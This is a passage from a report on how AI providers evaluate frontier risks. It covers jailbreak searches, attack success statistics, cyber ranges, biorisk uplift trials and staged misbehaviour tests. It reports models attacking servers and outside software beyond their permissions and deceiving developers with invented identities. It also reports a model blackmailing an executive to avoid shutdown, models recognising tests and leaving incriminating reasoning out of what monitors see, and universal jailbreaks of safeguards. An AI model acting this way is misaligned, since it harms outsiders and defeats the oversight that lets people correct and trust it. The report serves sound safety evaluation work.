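The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, applies this approach to universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. The institute's testers found one in every system they examined. With these jailbreaks, the models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards.

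The testers looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one in the first system took 10 minutes of expert time and relied on a weakness that was already public. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

A provider should be careful with a ratio based on two searches, because how long a tester takes to succeed depends a lot on luck. If success were equally likely in every hour of work, a single search of seven hours would be consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. It is therefore at least as convincing as the factor of 40 that a criminal could have found the first system's weakness by reading about it, but would have had to invent the attack on the second.

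The improvement was also uneven. Safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology, basic and widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all. Models with public parameters are especially hard to protect because users can cheaply remove their trained refusals and switch off any added filters. A provider therefore cannot cite the seven-hour result for biology as evidence about ransomware. A closer figure for cyberattacks comes from GPT-5.5, whose safeguards the institute broke in six hours, according to The Decoder. The resulting jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including those in which the model acted over several steps.

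A six-hour search may deter some attackers but not others. The ransomware group hopes to get about $100,000 from one company, so paying an expert $200 an hour, or $1,200 in total, would not deter it. Because the jailbreak is universal, the group could reuse it against the next victim for almost nothing until the provider noticed. The cost would matter more to a teenager without money or contacts. Monitoring could raise the cost for everyone if the provider detected the search and closed the account after an hour. An exercise should therefore state whether testers could lose their accounts.

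Time to a jailbreak also doesn't measure how useful the answer is. UK AI Security Institute testers measured whether a model complied, and they caution that a compliant answer may be wrong or of no use to a novice. For step 4, the provider needs to know how many hours the search took and to check that the ransomware works. If the testers run out of time before finding a jailbreak, they should report "more than 16 hours" rather than "secure", and describe the team.

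### What developers report

OpenAI reports that, in its own tests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent tries against Astra, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would still get through at least once 59% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This represents a determined criminal better than an average over single attempts does. OpenAI also used attackers that had played no part in Astra's training, so the model could not do well simply by memorizing them. Astra did better than earlier models.

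These tests leave out the filters that surround the model in ordinary use, so they are useful for measuring the protection the model provides by itself but understate the protection of the complete product. The institute's six-hour search, by contrast, targeted the safeguards GPT-5.5 would have in public use. Comparing the two results therefore can't establish which model is safer.

The comparison between Astra and older models may also favour Astra. OpenAI explains that automated attackers wrote the prompts in a separate fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to defeat past models, so those models are expected to score lower. If the company built the cyber set the same way, part of the gap between 59% and 91.5% comes from how it chose the prompts. A fairer comparison would give new attackers the same amount of time to search for failures in each model.

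The card also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent follows them instead of the user's. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, which means that about 2 in 1,000 succeeded, down from about 38. But OpenAI used the same family of automated attackers, GPT-Red, to both train and test the model, so other kinds of attackers might succeed more often.

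### Why success rates are hard to compare

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or more often of harmful aims, that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. In published comparisons, the rates often estimate different quantities because the number of attempts differs.

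In one earlier study, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and counted the request as a success if the most promising answer was harmful. For the established method, they used a single answer to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one.

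Repeated attempts can account for most of a high score. In another study, 31% of 160 undisguised requests succeeded on the first try against Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. When Chouldechova and colleagues allowed 50 answers per request, the undisguised requests succeeded 83% of the time. The best of 17 specialised methods had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts. The studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is unreliable, but the comparison suggests that providers should always report the success rate from repeating undisguised requests.

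The requests may be unsuitable for testing. That set of 160 contained ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities. On inspection, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would appear completely unsafe in this category, even though most users would want it to answer at least two of them.

Errors by the judge can create a difference where none exists. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures, the expected measured rate is

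Tα + F(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe models, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks and wrongly labels 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, these figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, and a provider could mistake this 14-point gap for a difference in safety.

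The problem gets worse as models become harder to break. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes would report a success rate of about 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported successes would be false. When a model is rarely broken, people therefore need to check the reported successes and a sample of the reported failures.

Teams and instructions also differ. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that success rates are specific to a particular session and may not be reproducible.

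The review also recommends repeating the exercise whenever the structure of an application changes. The results may be hard to compare with earlier ones, because a second team will have other ideas and even the same team will have learned from its first attempt. The model may also behave differently, since Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI advises against directly comparing Astra's safety scores with those in earlier system cards, because the policies, judges and test data change.

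### Discovery and measurement

Many red-teamers would reply that they never set out to measure anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarking because benchmarks compare models on harms that people already understand, whereas red-teamers look for new ones. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this point and criticize exercises whose results people turn into rates and compare.

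A red team that finds one serious and unexpected failure has succeeded, even if nobody can calculate a meaningful percentage from its work. But such an exercise doesn't support a provider's claim that its new model is "twice as robust". To make a comparative claim, the provider has to use the same aims, attempts, time and judge for both models.

The Code's requirement of reproducibility is similarly hard to meet, since no two searches are alike. The provider can still make each finding reproducible by saving the prompt, model version and settings, and running the prompt many times. Microsoft's team did something close to this when it tested an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts that mentioned a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, ran each 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team used its judgement to choose the prompts, but anyone with the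 same model could repeat the count.

Comparing the findings of two independent teams can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's 12, so its own 10 may be about a third of the total. That suggests about 30 weaknesses, of which the teams have found 18 and missed 12. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones.

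Red-teaming findings can later become a benchmark. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took its testers' prompts, had GPT-4 generate similar ones and ran the combined set automatically. Such a set makes it easy to check whether an old weakness has returned. It becomes less useful for finding new ones as developers train against it, so the provider still needs people or programs that can search beyond a fixed set of prompts.

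For step 4, a provider might report that two testers with the group's skills and ordinary accounts searched for two days each. One used a jailbreak to obtain working ransomware after 11 hours, and the same jailbreak worked for 14 of 20 related requests. Under the scenario's rule, the provider would then restrict help with attack code to verified security professionals. Before lifting the restriction, the provider would have to block that jailbreak and then have testers with at least as much skill and time search the repaired version.

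## Simulation of models, people and markets

Once the group has working ransomware, it still has to move through the company's network, and its success depends on what the defenders notice and how quickly they react. The provider needs a simulation to see how such a contest unfolds, because a fixed set of tasks or a search for jailbreaks doesn't show this. Simulations come in four rather different kinds.

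| Kind | What researchers build | What they score |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | A network of virtual computers for a model to attack | Steps completed, full successes, time and cost |
| Staged situation | A task in which a forbidden action would help | Share of runs in which the model takes that action |
| Artificial population or market | Many programmed agents that react to one another | Overall results, such as the number of attacks, under different rules |
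| Crisis exercise | An invented emergency for people to handle | Decisions, delays and misunderstandings |

Cyber ranges mainly measure a model's capability, and staged situations measure its propensity. Artificial populations and crisis exercises concern the world around the model, including the people who would have to respond to an attack.

### Cyber ranges

To build a range, evaluators connect virtual computers into a network, install software on them and hide a target, such as a confidential database. The model gets an objective, a computer with hacking tools and a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. It enters commands, reading each result before choosing the next, until it reaches the target or runs out of tokens.

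The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attacker must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and finally extract data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can also score partial progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

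AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

The average number of steps completed doesn't show how often a model finishes. A model that always stops after step 22 averages 22, but so does one that completes all 32 steps in half its attempts and stops after step 12 in the rest. Only the second would get the ransomware group to its target. Evaluators should therefore report complete successes as well as the average, and say where the failed attempts stopped. Mythos Preview failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial control equipment, but it got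 stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 successes on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time if both versions were equally able. The first success on "Cooling Tower" makes real improvement more likely.

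Neither range had active defenders or the defensive software common in companies, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Avoiding detection may be a separate skill from attacking networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

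AISI's next range, "Zero Energy", had stronger defences. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model has to recover the encoded password of the research network's chief administrator. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to prepare and that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

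AISI published the result on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Twelve runs are few enough that the 95% lower limit on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 78%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. A $100,000 ransom would cover the cost of almost 600 such runs.

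Several features of the range made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. A fault in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break in through its outer servers. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons and disabled the models' safeguards. Automatic security software was running, but nobody responded to its warnings.

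Other features made the range harder to attack than a real company's network, since it had no forgotten old systems or careless users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, but noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do in this range, since more money or a human partner could improve their results, but not for their chance of success against a company whose staff defend against the attack.

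For step 3 of the ransomware scenario, a provider could run a range 20 times without defenders and 20 times with a response team that can disconnect machines and reset passwords. Suppose the model succeeds in 18 runs without the team and 5 with it. The provider can then claim that a competent response stops most attacks of this kind, and the time from the first alarm to the theft shows how fast the response must be. A company that checks its alarms only once a week would be closer to the undefended case, so the provider should also report how many of the scenario's target companies have such a team.

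### Staged situations

In a staged situation, researchers give a model an ordinary goal and an obstacle that it can get around by doing something forbidden. They run the situation many times, and a person or another model reads the records and counts the runs in which the model did the forbidden thing. The researchers then change one detail, such as the wording of the instructions, to see what the behaviour depends on.

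OpenAI built a simulation after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the design. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. It placed a second copy of the flag on a server in the surrounding test system. The server had a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator, and exploiting it took about as much work as one of the benchmark's easier problems. The model had permission to attack only the assigned program. After hours of failure, it could keep trying or steal the flag from the server.

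GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had penalised Astra for cheating in other tasks but had not trained it on such traps, which suggests that the training generalised to an unfamiliar case. The test covered only two planted services, and OpenAI cautions that the absence of attacks doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

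Another staged situation gave the opposite ranking. AISI placed models in difficult mock cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated every response from the simulated internet, so the tested models could not reach any real system. Astra attacked software projects unrelated to its task. It invented identities to deceive developers and made useful contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

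Astra looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but less safe in AISI's. Both results can be correct. Astra may have learned to leave a test's own equipment alone but not outside software, or it may have detected that AISI's internet was fake. A provider should therefore describe the kind of misbehaviour it tested for and avoid claiming that one model is better behaved in general.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often Astra attacked. In the results that AISI supplied for the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later that month, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups or definitions of an attack. Astra asked for permission in 81% of runs, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automatic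 reply, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

### From a staged rate to ordinary use

AISI chose a situation likely to provoke attacks on outsiders and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so the 29.2% rate does not show how often Astra attacks outsiders during the tasks people give it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that, after its own incident in July, AISI wrote that nearly impossible tasks probably push models towards breaking rules, though some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

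The number of attacks in ordinary use depends on how often the situation occurs as well as on what the model does in it:

expected attacks = number of tasks × share of tasks with this situation × chance of an attack in it.

Suppose people give a model ten million tasks a day and one in a million resembles AISI's scene. Those ten tasks would lead to about three attacks a day if nothing blocked them. If only one task in 100 million resembles the scene, there would be about one attack a month. The staged test provides the last factor in the formula, and the provider has to use its monitoring data to estimate the share of tasks that resemble the scene.

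OpenAI also tried to estimate everyday behaviour directly. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model produce that turn instead. A language model imitated the tools, using a reconstruction of the employee's files. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%).

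This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of the decline may be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour. The method also replays only one turn, which gives little chance for a long series of failures like those in AISI's scene to develop. OpenAI's engineers may also give their agents different work from what the public gives them.

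### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by having another model read the tested model's reasoning and calculating the share of test runs in which that reasoning mentions a possible test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that this share rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run.

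Models mentioned being tested even more often in 2026. In Apollo's staged tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to mention a test, so models should be compared at the same reasoning effort.

In one of these tests, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment (whether its goals match what people intend), because Astra so often identified the scenario as a possible test and Apollo had only three days for testing.

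The count misses models that recognise a test without writing it down. It can also include remarks that have no effect on behaviour, so OpenAI separately counts runs in which such reasoning appears to lead to the action that evaluators scored. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and 57% fewer after excluding every case in which either model mentioned a test. This suggests that the suspicions the models wrote down had little effect on the comparison, but it doesn't rule out an effect from unwritten ones.

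An older experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had models handle a fictional company's e-mail, from which they learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

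Making a test realistic takes more than removing the word "test" from the instructions. AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. AISI reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Replaying real work produces a more realistic simulation. To check its imitation of Codex, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol an original record and a simulated one and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated records 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. That is a good result, though a more capable judge might spot more differences. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several earlier models.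 Either the replay still contains clues that it is a test, or Astra is more likely than the earlier models to mention one in any setting. Running Astra on new, real tasks and counting the same remarks would help to separate these explanations.

### The safety cost of realism

Evaluators can make a test more convincing by giving the model real tools and a real internet connection, but this also lets the model reach people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total. According to OpenAI, AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet.

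AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unauthorised action on the internet. In the worst, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to help it unknowingly. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. In its technical report, quoted by Willison, AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

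In four other incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. A model that is usually right when it judges its surroundings to be artificial can therefore do real damage when it is wrong once. This also weakens the argument that an attack in a simulation is harmless because the model knew it wasn't real.

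AISI later ran "Zero Energy" without internet access, and used language models to imitate the internet when it tested Astra's attacks on outside software. Both arrangements protect outsiders but make the tests somewhat less realistic, because an agent without internet access cannot download new tools, and Astra sometimes noticed errors in the imitation. A provider can recover some of the realism by stocking a local server with the tools an attacker would download. It should also check the network's boundaries before each run and have someone watching who can stop the agent.

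### Artificial populations and markets

Some parts of a risk arise from many people reacting to one another. If a cheap model makes ransomware more profitable, more groups may attack. Companies may respond by improving their defences, and the groups may move on to companies that haven't. An agent-based model represents each group and company as a small program with rules for what it does next. Researchers let the programs act in turn over many rounds and record the totals. They repeat this with different random events (a Monte Carlo calculation), since a single run may be unusual.

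In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca simulated officials who receive more reports of AI risks than they can handle. The officials followed one of four policies: taking reports in order of arrival, picking them at random, taking the highest priority first, or balancing priority against covering different types of risk. The two policies that considered priority dealt better with severe risks, especially those reported by experts, but could neglect problems that ordinary users reported. People whose reports go unanswered may stop sending them, which would distort the officials' picture of the risks.

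A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose 30 reports from experts and 70 from users arrive each week, and the officials can handle 40. If they take the experts' reports first, they have time for only 10 from users and ignore 60. If a fifth of the ignored users stop reporting each week, about 16 user reports a week remain after ten weeks. User reports would have fallen by about three quarters although the underlying problems had not changed. If only a twentieth stopped each week, about 46 would remain.

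The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size, which depends on how quickly people give up. Officials could measure how quickly this happens by following a sample of people who file reports. Researchers can test the whole model by setting its rules with data from one period and checking whether it reproduces data from another. Cebrian and colleagues compared their results with several real datasets, including one of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

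Researchers can also have language models play the people in a simulation. This avoids writing a rule for every reaction but makes it harder to know why a simulated person did something. Park, Zou and colleagues tested how well this works in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model each interview and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, the model would get about 68% right.

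This is good evidence about survey answers, but much weaker evidence about what people do over months or under pressure from others. A provider that uses artificial voters to study harmful manipulation should first test them on an experiment already run with real people, ideally one published after the model was trained, so that the model can't have memorised the results. If the artificial voters change their minds twice as often as the real ones did, the provider shouldn't use them to estimate how many people propaganda would persuade. They may still help it choose which messages to test on volunteers.

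### Crisis exercises

The harm an attack does also depends on how people respond, and an exercise lets organisers observe the response before a real emergency. The organisers write a timeline of events, assign roles and release information in stages, often incomplete or contradictory as it would be in reality. Observers record who decided what, when, and with what information. Afterwards the participants explain their decisions, which helps organisers tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or from a message that nobody read.

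For the ransomware scenario, the provider could bring together its own staff, a national cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and several logistics companies. In the first hour, three companies report encrypted files. In the third hour, an investigator finds signs that the attackers used the provider's model, but the evidence fits two customer accounts. By the sixth hour, 40 companies are offline and a hospital is running short of supplies. The provider must decide whether to close both accounts, restrict the model for everyone or wait for better evidence.

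The organisers can measure how long the provider takes to restrict access and to inform the authorities, and how many companies are attacked in the meantime. If the staff need nine hours because only one absent manager may close a large customer's account, the provider has found a weakness that no test of the model would have revealed. It can then change the rule and repeat the exercise with a different team and timeline, so that participants cannot rely on remembering the right answer.

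Exercises can also cover the events that lead to a crisis. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies that compete to develop powerful AI, while facilitators decide the consequences of their choices. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 of these games, held over four years. In the games, races between players were often destabilising, and cooperation between states was important for avoiding catastrophe.

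A pattern that recurs in many games is more convincing than the outcome of one, but all 43 games share the designers' assumptions about how AI develops and what governments can do. If the rules make cooperation the only way to avoid disaster, a finding that cooperation matters only restates that assumption. The organisers also choose situations that force difficult decisions, so disaster in 20 of 43 games does not imply a 47% chance of disaster in the world. A provider can use an exercise to find missing steps in its scenario and estimate how long a response would take, but it needs other evidence to estimate how often the crisis will occur.

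## Which methods suit which risk

No provider has the resources to use every method on every risk in equal depth. The answers to four questions about a risk largely determine where the effort should go.

- Is there a human adversary? If people have to choose to cause the harm, red-teamers can imitate their search for help, and forecasters have to estimate how many will try. A model that displaces bookkeepers needs no attacker, so a red team would have nobody to imitate.
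- Can evaluators test the harmful step safely? They can let a model break into a practice network. They can't release a pathogen to see whether it spreads, so they have to test a harmless stand-in and argue from the result.
- Does the harm need many interactions? One answer may be enough to give away dangerous instructions. A shift in public opinion takes many conversations, and studying it requires experiments with people, simulations or data from real use.
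- Are there past cases? Common crimes supply base rates. For harms that have hardly ever happened, forecasters depend on judgement that nobody can score for decades.

### Biological weapons: what models know

A person planning a biological attack would need weeks or months of skilled work. Evaluators can't test the harmful step, and there have been too few attacks to estimate usefully how often they happen. Researchers have therefore tested what models know, asked experts how dangerous that knowledge would be, and watched beginners try to use it in a laboratory. The results seem to contradict each other. Almost all of them concern biology, so they are poor evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the Code treats as part of the same risk.

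The best-known measure of knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. A random guess on a five-statement question is right about once in 32 attempts, so low percentages can still reflect real knowledge.

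Experts averaged 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to anything except language models and colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026).

Newer scores need some care to interpret. The VCT result in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 of 279 questions that don't require images, so it isn't comparable with a score on the whole test. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. On one of the biology tests in the same report, the five leading models are within one point of each other, which is too close to rank them.

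A high score shows that a model knows things few virologists know, but not that a beginner can get that knowledge out of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answer questions from the VCT and other written tests. The participants alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. On the VCT they scored 27.7% with models, higher than the experts, and 5.1% without. Across the study, 89.6% of participants reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

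Across all eight sets of tasks, accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, roughly 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models helped less when people already had the right source. In one long virology task, all participants received the key scientific paper, and those with models scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without. Model refusals and an error in the instructions affected that task, but the result suggests that finding the paper would have been much of the work.

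### What experts thought the knowledge would mean

A score doesn't give the probability of harm, so researchers asked experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

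The institute then asked how the estimate would change if models reached certain levels of ability by early 2026. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% amounts to a 3% risk, and an annual risk of 1.5% amounts to 14%.

Most of the experts did not expect models to reach this threshold until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risk, found that o3 had reached it by April 2025.

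The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added danger. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase, but part of that reduction depends on suppliers and legislators, whom AI providers do not control.

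### What beginners managed in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a human uplift trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

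Each participant worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught safety and set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%).

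So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% in the group with models.

The trial gives a firmer limit on the increase in percentage points. A standard calculation from the two counts puts the top of the 95% interval at about 7 points. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, considers what would happen if models caused a 10-point rise in the share of science and engineering students able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Combined with significant results in a study of how attackers would operate, this would raise the annual probability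 of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, or from 0.15% to 1.0% in the PDF edition. The mid-2025 models probably had a smaller effect than 10 points, since the trial's tasks were easier than making such a pathogen.

Participants who had the models succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, and their completion rate was higher for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

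The result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions from 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 27% with models and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. Specialists had thus underestimated how well models would score on a test, but overestimated what beginners would do with the models.

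### How all three can be right

The test measures what a model knows, the survey estimates how likely an epidemic is, and the trial measures what a beginner can do in eight weeks. A model's knowledge contributes to an attack only if a user can get it from the model and apply it in the laboratory, and much of it can be lost at either step.

Novices' scores on the VCT rose more than fivefold, but their completion rate in the laboratory did not rise. Differences between the models explain little of this contrast, because Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used much the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

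Some of the loss occurs because beginners don't know what to ask or which answers to distrust. On many written tests, models alone scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have given the model a lot of useful information. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more successful on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

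*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the records of a task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task, so poor manual skill seemed to explain the other failures. But notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had, in their last attempt, used a combination that could have worked. The success rate in the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 were perhaps also the more able participants, so the other 27 might have done worse even with the right choice.

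Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result will go out of date sooner than if the main obstacle were manual skill.

The survey's 1.5% is compatible with both results because the experts were judging a hypothetical case. They may have assumed that a model that matched the best virologists on a test would also be a good guide in the laboratory. The test score came years earlier than they expected, but Hong and colleagues found little sign of that practical help.

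Parry and colleagues' forecasters partly support this reading. They also put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, although o3 had passed the VCT threshold months earlier. The comparison is rough because they were different people and their definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But a provider can't use the earlier conditional estimate to claim that the annual risk is now 1.5%.

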